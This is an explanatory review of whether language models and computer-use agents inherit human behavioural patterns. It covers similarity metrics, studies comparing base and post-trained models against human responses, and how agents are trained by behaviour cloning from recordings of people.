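# Do language models inherit human patterns of interaction, and does the imitation carry over to new interfaces?

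## What the question means and how human-likeness is measured

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text using a very large body of examples, most of which people wrote. Many current models also take images as input and can output actions as well as words. Developers build them in two stages. Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, produces a base model. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to make the base model a useful assistant, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and is rewarded for success, without demonstrations to copy.

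People produced most of the material that language models are trained on, and they designed websites and desktop programs for human eyes and hands. This raises the question of whether a model operates such software as a person would. One part of the question is how much of any resemblance comes from the human data and how much has another cause. The other is whether the resemblance persists on interfaces unlike those in the data.

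### How a model operates a computer

A GUI agent is a model that operates a graphical user interface, with its windows, buttons and menus. One that works inside a browser is called a web agent. The model outputs text, which a separate program called the harness turns into clicks and keystrokes. The harness then sends the model what appears on the screen. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

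In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends this instruction to the model, followed by a screenshot when the model requests one. The model then returns a short structured message with instructions to left-click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top, then take another screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the new screen and sends it to the model, which returns the next action. This loop continues until a reply contains no actions. One reply can also contain a few actions, such as clicking on the search bar, typing and taking a screenshot.

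Differences between harnesses affect what we can compare. In one setup OpenAI describes, the model writes short scripts that act on the page's code. A script may do a task without the clicking and scrolling a person would use.

### What the human data record

Models learn about human behaviour from several kinds of data. The largest source is ordinary text, including manuals, forum answers and complaints about software. A model can learn from this text that people save a document through the File menu, but the text contains almost no records of people clicking. Dialogue shows how people ask, answer and correct one another. Click logs preserve the order of people's choices but often omit what was on the screen. For example, the browsing data used in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) list the address of each page, the time of the visit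 and the seconds of activity there.

A demonstration pairs each screen with the action someone took on it, so it is the most direct material for imitation. Some demonstrations come from other models, and any human habits in them are second-hand. Screen video, unlike click logs, shows every change on the screen but not the keystrokes and clicks that caused the changes, so developers have to infer those first.

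### Four levels of similarity

Suppose a person and an agent each have to buy the same kettle from an online shop. They may reach the same outcome by ordering the right kettle. They may take the same next action on any given screen. They may follow the same route through the whole task, with the same searches, product pages and returns to the list. They may also make the same physical movements, with the same cursor path and speed, typing rhythm and pauses.

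Agreement at one level implies little about the others, and even at the first level, similar average success rates can hide differences between tasks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 84 tasks in keyboard-operated terminal programs to six experienced users and an agent. The people succeeded on 76.4% of first attempts and the agent on 82.9% of its runs. Across tasks, however, the rank correlation between human and agent success rates was only 0.35, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.57. The agent did well and the people badly on five tasks, and the reverse happened on six, so these differences partly cancelled out in the average.

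Whether two routes look alike also depends on how finely they are described. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S, for example, are different operations that accomplish the same thing. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled the same recordings at several levels, from single mouse and keyboard operations up to methods (such as "open" or "edit") and goals. They then scored pairs of recordings from 0 to 100 by how much their short sequences of labels overlapped. At the level of operations, an agent scored 42.8 against sighted users, far below the 86.2 those users scored against each other. At the level of methods, the agent scored 73.5, close to the users' 76.8.

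The model often doesn't control how the cursor moves. Anthropic's click command consists of a pair of coordinates, and the harness determines whether the cursor jumps there or glides. A jump is therefore good evidence that no hand moved the cursor, but it tells us little about what the model learned from people.

### Why similarity does not prove inheritance

An agent can behave like people without having learned the behavior from them. The simplest reason is that the task or interface may leave no choice. If a form has three required fields and one Submit button, every successful user will fill in all three fields and press the button.

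Hu and colleagues found that their agent's key sequences resembled people's more closely on tasks where people's sequences resembled each other, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.63 across four measures of similarity. We would expect this if the task dictates the steps, but also if the agent inherited human habits, because where people all do the same thing, the written record will describe it consistently. The choice of programs counts somewhat against inheritance. The researchers used only projects created in 2026 to limit overlap with the models' pretraining data, so the agent had probably not learned the habits of these programs' users. It could still have learned general conventions, such as using the arrow keys to move through a list.

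Human-like behaviour may also result from an instruction. Researchers who want to simulate a user often tell the model to act like one, sometimes giving it an age, an occupation or a temperament. If the model then hesitates and double-checks, this shows that it can produce such behaviour on request. Testing whether it does so without being told to requires running the same model without the instruction.

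Optimisation can also produce human-like behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing a task, perhaps for finishing it quickly, and people want to finish quickly too. Both may come to use the search box instead of going through ten pages of listings because searching is faster.

Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi on what language models mean for linguistics, repeats an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao in which two students get the same mark on an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. The argument is sound that we can't tell from the mark alone which student cheated, but we might still find out by looking at how each one prepared.

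We also can't infer that a base model failed to absorb human habits just because an agent built on it behaves unlike a person. Later training may have replaced those habits, or the harness may give them no way to appear.

### Comparisons that test for inheritance

Another way to study human-likeness is to change a model's training and observe how its behaviour changes. One such test compares a base model with its post-trained version. The base model has only been trained to predict mostly human-made data, so any human-like behaviour it shows cannot come from post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made this comparison on transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and found that the base model predicted people's responses better in almost every pair. These were typed responses, though, and a base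 model's fit to them may not carry over to clicks.

A second method is to test one model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, in this case records of human actions. If the model behaves more like people afterwards, the records are the likely cause. The test must use new tasks, because on old ones the model might only be repeating what it saw. Binz and colleagues ran such a test with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, and its match to people improved on experiments outside its training set. This shows that a model can acquire human patterns from human records, but a given commercial agent with a different training history may have acquired its behaviour another way.

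*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a design it calls cross-tuning to test where cognitive biases come from. It takes two pretrained models, each with its own instruction dataset, and trains each model separately on both datasets, then tests the resulting four models for 32 biases. If models with the same pretraining show similar biases whichever dataset they were trained on, the biases come from pretraining, but if the similarity is between models trained on the same dataset, they come from the instructions. The same design would suit GUI agents, with two base models and two collections of demonstrations.

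### The measures

All of these comparisons need a number for "closer to people". For single responses the most informative one is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which depends on how much probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A response may consist of several tokens, the word fragments that a language model outputs one at a time. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies the measure to people's answers about program code, sums over them:

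$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid c,\, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the person's response and $c is everything that came before it. A lower loss is better. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the response a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

A model scores better on this measure if it predicts people's mistakes. In one transcript from Binz and colleagues, a participant who has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones sees "seaplane" and presses the key for invented words. A model that is certain of the correct answer scores badly on this trial. To score well over a whole session, it has to assign some probability to the errors people make.

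A choice among ten options is harder to predict than a choice between two, so raw values from different experiments are hard to compare. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) therefore rescales the average NLL as $(\ln k - \mathrm{NLL})/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of options. Random guessing scores 0, and a model that assigns probability 1 to every actual response scores 1. A model that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

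Exact-match accuracy is cruder. Over $n$ recorded situations, it is the share in which the model's predicted action $\hat a_i$ equals the person's action $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Measuring accuracy requires a rule for when a predicted action equals the human one. For a click, the usual rule accepts any point within the button the person clicked. Accuracy also ignores how confident the model was. Suppose people choose the left of two links 70% of the time, and one model gives that link a probability of 0.7 while another gives it 0.99. Both models predict "left" every time and score 70%. Their average negative log-likelihoods (NLL), where lower is better, are 0.61 and 1.39, against 0.69 for a coin toss, so by this measure the overconfident model predicts people's choices worse than a coin toss does.

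For whole routes, the standard tool is edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Lev stands for Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced the count. A different approach drops most of the order and keeps only the steps. A transition graph has a node for each kind of screen and an arrow for each move from one to the next. To compare two graphs, take the set $E$ of the most frequent arrows in each and divide the number they share by the number that occur in either:

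$$J = \frac{|E_{\text{agent}} \cap E_{\text{human}}|}{|E_{\text{agent}} \cup E_{\text{human}}|}$$

*Same Outcomes, Different Journeys* (Movin, Hauff and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap for an audio-streaming app. The values are lower than one might expect. For example, two lists of ten arrows with five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or one third.

None of these numbers has a meaning until one knows how much people differ among themselves. That is the human-human baseline, and the most direct way to use it is a ratio:

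$$R = \frac{D_{\text{agent-human}}}{D_{\text{human-human}}}$$

The ratio divides the average distance from the agent to each person on a task by the average distance between pairs of people on the same task. A ratio of 1 means the agent is, on average, as far from people as they are from each other.

### A worked example

Two people and an agent buy the same item. Person A's actions are search, open, back, open, buy. Person B's actions are search, open, open, buy. The agent's actions are search, search, open, buy.

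Deleting "back" turns A's sequence into B's, so their distance is 1/5, or 0.2. Getting from the agent's sequence to A's takes one substitution and one insertion, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. Getting from the agent's to B's takes one substitution, which gives 1/4, or 0.25. The agent's average distance from the two people is therefore 0.325, and dividing this by the distance between them gives a ratio of 0.325/0.2 = 1.625. By this measure, the agent differs from the two people about 60% more than they differ from each other.

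That conclusion depends on the choice of distance. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of computer users, uses the same ratio but first cuts both sequences to the length of the shorter one. Cutting A's sequence to four actions removes the purchase and makes the two people look much less alike. The overlap of transitions, with actions instead of screens as the nodes and $1 - J$ as the distance, gives yet another result.

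| Distance | A and B | Agent and A | Agent and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, full sequences | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.63 |
| Edit distance, cut to the shorter length | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One minus transition overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

So the agent comes out as less human-like than a person, equally human-like, or slightly more so, depending on the distance measure. Sequences this short exaggerate the effect, and two people are far too few for a baseline, but in real studies too, ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same distance measure. The ratio also becomes unstable where people nearly all agree, because the denominator approaches zero and a single odd step by the agent produces a very large value.

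An agent that always takes the most typical route will have a ratio below 1, because it is closer to most people than they are to one another, much as a group's average is closer to its members than they are to each other. Such an agent lacks people's variety, so the low ratio does not make it more human than they are. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. The agent was about as close to a person as another person would be, but far more repetitive than a group of people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity of key sequences was 28.6 between two people and 34.1 between a person and the agent, a gap too small to be reliable. Repeated runs of the agent scored between 73.9 and 85.7 against each other, depending on the measure.

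### How predictable people are

The same caution applies to exact-match accuracy, which has to be judged against how predictable people are. A model that predicts 55% of people's next clicks is close to the best possible if no predictor could exceed 60%, but it misses much of what it could have predicted if the limit is 95%.

Kulshrestha and colleagues estimated such a limit for web browsing from one month of records from German internet users, 1,455 of whom had left long enough histories. For each user they measured the entropy rate $S$, the uncertainty in bits about the next site that remains after one has taken account of the user's past patterns. With $N$ as the number of different sites the user visited, the highest achievable accuracy $\Pi$ solves

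$$S = H_b(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $H_b(\Pi) = -\Pi\log_2\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)$ is the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right. The remaining term is the uncertainty about which other site it will be if the prediction is wrong. For a user with 101 sites and two bits of remaining uncertainty, the limit is about 81%.

The limit averaged 85% for predicting which site a user would be on in the next minute. Much of that is because people tend to stay on the same site, which is easy to predict. For predicting the next different site, the limit fell to between about 60% and 70%. It was also lower for individual pages than for whole sites, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how finely the researchers divided up the web. The limit applies only to predictions based solely on the list of past visits. A model that also receives the screen, or knows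 what the user is trying to do, could exceed it.

*A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) takes a more practical approach to the same problem. At every step of 52 recorded editing sessions, four leading models each tried twice to predict what the person would do next, using the edit history and an image of the sheet. For 68% of the person's changes, at least one of the eight attempts was right. The benchmark treats this figure as a ceiling, but it is only a rough one. It is too high a target for one model, because a single prediction can't draw on the best of eight attempts. However, a better model might well predict some of the changes that all eight missed.

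## What models take from human text, and what later training changes

During pretraining, a model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to give slightly more probability to the token the writer used. The model learns about people without being explicitly taught, because their knowledge, habits and mistakes affect what they write.

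### From predicting text to predicting people

The quantity that training reduces is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same measure that researchers use to score a model's match to people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the goal of training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\left[-\ln p_\theta(u \mid c)\right]$$

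where $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is the continuation, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training texts.

This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. Suppose that after the words "The page froze, so I", 60% of writers continue with "refreshed it" and 40% with "closed the tab". A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. One that assigns 0.99 to refreshing and 0.01 to closing the tab has an average loss of 1.85, because its loss is high whenever a writer closes the tab. Training therefore pushes the model to produce less common responses, including mistaken ones, about as often as people write them.

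The proportions also depend on who is writing. A text rarely describes its author, but the author's vocabulary, spelling and opinions are clues, and a model that picks up on them predicts the rest of the text better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Kang and colleagues treat human text as a mixture over such speakers:

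$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of human text and $z$ is the state of the writer, such as their beliefs, goals and emotions. The equation weights each possible writer by how well they fit the text so far, then averages what they would write next. Suppose half the people who describe a frozen page are technicians, who mention clearing the cache 60% of the time, and the others mention it 10% of the time. The best prediction is a 35% chance that the writer will mention it. If the text contains a phrase that technicians use four times as often as others, the chance that the writer is a technician rises to 80% and the prediction rises to 50%.

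The equation describes a perfect predictor trained on representative text, but real training text is not representative. People rarely write a forum post about a page that loaded after one refresh, so a model that matches the text perfectly may still overestimate how often refreshing fails.

Kang and colleagues tested how close real base models come to this ideal. If a model has captured how people write, it should assign about the same probability to human text as to text it generates itself. They used five collections of conversations to compare seven models before and after instruction tuning. The base models assigned nearly equal probability to both kinds of text, while the instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own output and much lower probability to human text. However, the base models sometimes went off topic, and over long conversations they could lose track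 of what the speaker wanted.

### How later training narrows the distribution

Instruction tuning often keeps the same training objective but changes the text. The answers in the new examples all come from one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant, so the model no longer has to infer who is speaking. In Kang and colleagues' terms, the personality in $z$ stops depending on the context.

Developers then usually train the model with a reward, which may reflect human judgements of which responses are better. A common form of this training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a known result for where such training ends up:

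$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The starting model gives response $x$ the probability $\pi_0(x)$, the reward is $r(x)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that when an opponent cheats them in a game, 60% of people retaliate and 40% keep cooperating, and the starting model assigns the same probabilities. If cooperation earns one point more than retaliation and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model's probability of retaliating falls to 17%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it falls to 3%. In the same way, rewarding correct answers makes the model less likely to repeat human errors.

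### The Psych-201 study

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to measure the effect of post-training. Psych-201 is a collection of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, on topics ranging from word recognition and memory to gambling and moral dilemmas. Each transcript describes one person's whole session in text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response.

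The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, which all have public weights. For each response, a model received the transcript up to that point, and its score was the negative log-likelihood (NLL) it assigned to the participant's actual response. All scores came from participants set aside for testing, who made up 10% of each dataset, up to a maximum of 100.

Almost every base model predicted people better than its post-trained versions did. On average, similarity to people fell by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 after training on images. The study reports these differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values.

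The gap has also grown across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the growing gap reflects a change in post-training.

Post-training made models less similar to people in every domain, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the rules of thumb people reason with, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. For language tasks, they point out that base models are trained to model human language, while later training has other aims. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

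Researchers often try to make a model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues placed an imaginary interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where these were available. The effect on the model's predictions ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. It stayed close to zero even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This may be because the participant's earlier responses in the transcript already reveal most of what the description could add. The result concerns predictions about individuals, so a description may still help a model reproduce the average answers of a group.

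### How strong the evidence is

All of these effects fall below 0.2, the value of d conventionally called small. That convention can mislead here because d divides the average difference by the spread, and the spread is wide when some human responses are far harder to predict than others. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reported a d of 0.20 when fine-tuning on human choices lowered the average NLL from 0.58 to 0.44, which is equivalent to raising the probability of a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%. An effect of 0.14 is smaller but not negligible, and it is unlikely to be due to chance because it is consistent across models.

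Post-training must have changed which response some models favour, because their accuracy fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Binz and colleagues argue that if the models had only become more deterministic, they should still pick the most common response as often as before, so their accuracy should not fall. Overconfidence may still account for part of the loss, since it worsens the NLL even when a model favours the option most people choose, and Binz and colleagues rule it out only as the sole cause.

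The transcript format does not seem to explain the result either. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat format, which the main comparison did not use. Adding it made the models' predictions worse.

Besides being limited to text transcripts, the study says nothing direct about most commercial models, because outsiders can't run their base versions.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar result with different data, but only for some situations. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But the post-trained model predicted people better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

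The switch also occurred within single games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round onward base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that people stay closer to textbook behaviour when they have no history to react to. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions were also closer to that equilibrium than base models' predictions. Once a game has a history, people retaliate, return favours and bluff, and base models predict this behaviour better.

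This partly conflicts with Psych-201, where post-training reduced similarity in every domain, including gambling. The difference may come from the method. Psych-201 shows the model the participant's earlier choices, so the model has a history to draw on for most responses. Shapira and colleagues also scored models by correlation, which doesn't penalise overconfidence as NLL does.

### What Centaur shows

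Later training can also make a model more human-like. To build Centaur, Binz and colleagues added trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained them on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict what people chose, not how experimenters write instructions.

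The improvement extended beyond the training data. The training set included a task about spaceships travelling to planets in search of treasure. When the same task was presented as a story about magic carpets, Centaur's NLL was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for the original Llama. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training set, Centaur's NLL was 1.65, compared with Llama's 1.92. In the later Psych-201 study, Centaur's average gain on experiments outside its training set was 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10.

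So the effect of later training depends on what it rewards. Centaur's training used the same objective as pretraining, applied to records of human choices, whereas ordinary post-training aims for helpful or correct answers. Centaur also kept its scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests that a model can become more human-like without losing ability. The experiment doesn't show whether one model can be both a good assistant and a good imitation of people.

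Critics doubt that Centaur learned how people approach the tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested the model on four tasks. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the choices were left.

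A third version replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, and Centaur still predicted people's real choices. The critics take this as a failure to follow instructions. But the participants in the transcript clearly weren't following that order, so a good predictor of their behaviour should ignore it. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

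Centaur has a more serious problem when it generates its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but may never switch when it makes the choices itself. They tested Centaur on a task in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 trials. In some runs Centaur never switched. A Llama model without the psychological training predicted choices less accurately, but its own choices shifted more realistically after the swap. The reference data in this task came from a simple learning model, so the comparison with people is only indirect.

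On a second task, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data. People explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported in the Centaur paper that the model earned about as much as people on this task and explored to a similar degree. The two groups looked at different statistics, and a model can match people's average reward without changing its choices over time as people do. This distinction matters for an agent because each screen it sees results from its own earlier actions.

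### Where biases come from

Cognitive biases, systematic departures from logical or consistent judgement, are a useful test of inheritance because nobody deliberately trains a model to have them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped the instruction datasets of two models, OLMo and T5. Models that shared their pretraining ended up with more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

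Both scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human text they learned from. Some of the biases hardly appeared before instruction tuning. On a test of whether prior beliefs distort judgements of invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after tuning, and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. The paper interprets this as a hidden tendency that pretraining creates and later training brings out or changes.

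Other biases seem to originate in post-training. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that chatbots favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not show this pattern. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the base model and Centaur had neither. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) disputes that the bias towards "no" has anything to do with moral judgement. Even if it is right, the chatbots are still more sensitive to wording than people are.

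Both origins appear in a study that followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked for arbitrary choices on 4,442 topics, 30 times each, then put every question into 30 everyday situations to see whether the most common answer stayed the same. When asked for a popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned model always answered "Monarch", and it gave the same answer in 93% of the everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of its attempts, but in only 13% of the situations, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket.

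| Training stage | Favourite answer survives rewording | Favourite answer depends on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of topics | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the stable preferences were thus present before post-training, while the wording-dependent ones increased in number during it. The base model already favoured Monarch, but its usual random number was 1, and the researchers found an instruction example with the answer 42. They could trace only a small fraction of preferences to a single example. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people share these preferences.

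The content of the later training matters as well as its type. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of two versions of Olmo. The chat version acquired the preference when it was trained on pairs of better and worse assistant replies. The reasoning version had the same type of training, but its pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, and it did not acquire the preference.

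### The assistant as a learned character

Post-training may produce the Assistant by selecting and refining one of the many people, fictional characters and AI systems that a model learns to simulate during pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) attributes this account, called the persona selection model, to Marks and colleagues (2026).

*Story Imprinting* tested a consequence of this idea by fine-tuning models on stories about human characters, with no examples of how an assistant should behave. Some of the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant, which would be hard to explain if the model represented people and the Assistant entirely separately. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in instruction-tuned ones, so post-training had reorganised something that was already there.

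Developers can also shape the character on purpose. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues fine-tuned three models to take on 11 personas, including a humorous one and a malevolent one. The default character isn't fully stable, though. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual persona during a conversation with a simulated user in distress.

On this view, human patterns that an assistant doesn't normally show may still exist in the model. Shapira and colleagues' results fit this. Post-trained models predicted people better than base models did in one-shot games, so they had clearly not lost their knowledge of human behaviour. However, the other patterns are hard to bring out by prompting. When the prompt asked both models in a pair to be selfish or emotional, the base model still won about 95% of the comparisons. The interviews in Psych-201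 helped just as little.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the Assistant comes from people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes it as a patchwork of many speakers, with values that may include some nobody intended. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats it as more special. Post-trained models can distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models, often from a sentence or two, while base models can't. A model could hardly have copied this ability from human writers, so at least this part of the Assistant seems to come from later training.

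## Learning to use a computer from recordings of people

Ordinary text contains few records of people clicking, so developers also train models on recordings of people using computers. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to output the action the person took in each recorded situation.

### How behaviour cloning works

*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way of collecting the data. Paid workers did tasks on real websites while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and saved screenshots. A reviewer then checked each recording, and workers corrected or repeated the ones that failed. The full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

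Each step of a trajectory becomes one training example. The model receives the task instruction, the current screenshot, the page's address and title, and up to ten earlier actions. An image encoder cuts the screenshot into small squares and turns them into tokens. *Watch and Learn*, by Song, Song and colleagues (2025), uses a grid of 32 by 32 squares, which gives 1,024 tokens. The model is trained to output a line of text with a short "thought" about the step and a command. MolmoWeb writes click positions as percentages of the page's visible width and height, so a click at pixel (640, 180) in a 1,280 by 720 window becomes (50, 25).

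Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of this output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} \ln p_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid g, o_t, h_t, y_{t,<j})$$

Here $g$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is the screenshot at step $t$, $h_t$ is the record of earlier actions, and $y_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the target output. The model uses the screenshot to make its prediction but isn't trained to predict it.

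This is the same objective as in pretraining, so a cloned model should also learn how often people take each action. But if 70% of demonstrators use the search box and 30% use the menu, an agent that always takes the most likely action will search every time. Gupta and colleagues found that always taking the most likely action also hurt performance. Their agent completed 61.4% of tasks this way on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, compared with 68.5% when it sampled actions from its probabilities. Without sampling, it could get stuck repeating the same click or scroll.

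Positions on the screen raise a similar problem. Suppose half the users click a button at the left edge of a page and the other half click an equivalent button at the right edge. A model trained to minimise the squared distance to people's clicks would aim for the middle, where there may be no button. Song and colleagues instead divide each axis into 1,000 bins and have their model assign a probability to each bin, so it can represent both locations.

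### From logged actions to video

World of Bits, a 2017 platform of small web tasks, combined recordings of people's mouse and keyboard actions with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, in 2021, OpenAI recorded people answering questions with a simplified text browser, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the same commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage.

Recordings of people using computers are expensive to collect. AgentNet, the OpenCUA project's dataset, covers more than 200 applications and websites on three operating systems. According to Song and colleagues, collecting its 22,000 tasks took six months and cost over $32,000, or about $1.45 per task.

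Screen recordings are plentiful online, but they don't come with a list of actions. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) solved this problem for Minecraft. It used a small amount of contractor data to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the screens before and after it. It then used this model to label online videos and trained an agent on them by behaviour cloning. The agent could take only the last six seconds into account.

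### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* applies this method to general computer use. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labelled by contractors, then used it to label 11 million hours more. Its agent, FDM-1, learned from part of that larger set to predict the next key press, scroll or mouse movement. FDM-1, released in February 2026, works on video at 30 frames per second and writes no reasoning before it acts.

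The labelling model has an easier job than the agent because it can look ahead. For a video with frames $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the two models estimate

$$\text{labeller: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \qquad \text{agent: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Some actions can only be identified from later frames. When someone copies a phone number with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may not change. A minute later the whole number appears at once in a form, which reveals both the paste and the earlier copy. FDM-1's labeller therefore processes all the frames of a clip together. It starts with every action blank, fills in those it can predict most confidently, and uses these to work out the rest over 16 rounds.

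Mouse movements need a compact code because the cursor can move in more than eight million ways between frames on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, measures each part as a fraction of the screen, and assigns it to one of 49 bins, which leaves 2,401 combinations. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the code keeps the fine adjustments people make near a button but rounds off fast sweeps across the screen. The model also predicts where the next click will land, which helps it steer the cursor accurately.

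FDM-1 learns the path of the cursor as well as its destination, so its training data could teach it human-like movement. But Standard Intelligence has not reported comparing the model's cursor paths with people's.

Standard Intelligence compared training on inferred labels with training on contractor recordings. The model trained on inferred labels did better on tests of hitting targets, remembering symbols and manipulating interface elements. It also improved on typing and verbal tests, but more slowly than with contractor data, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The contractor run ended early because its data had started to repeat. Inferred labels are unlikely to be more accurate than direct logs, so their advantage on the mouse tests probably comes from the amount and variety of video.

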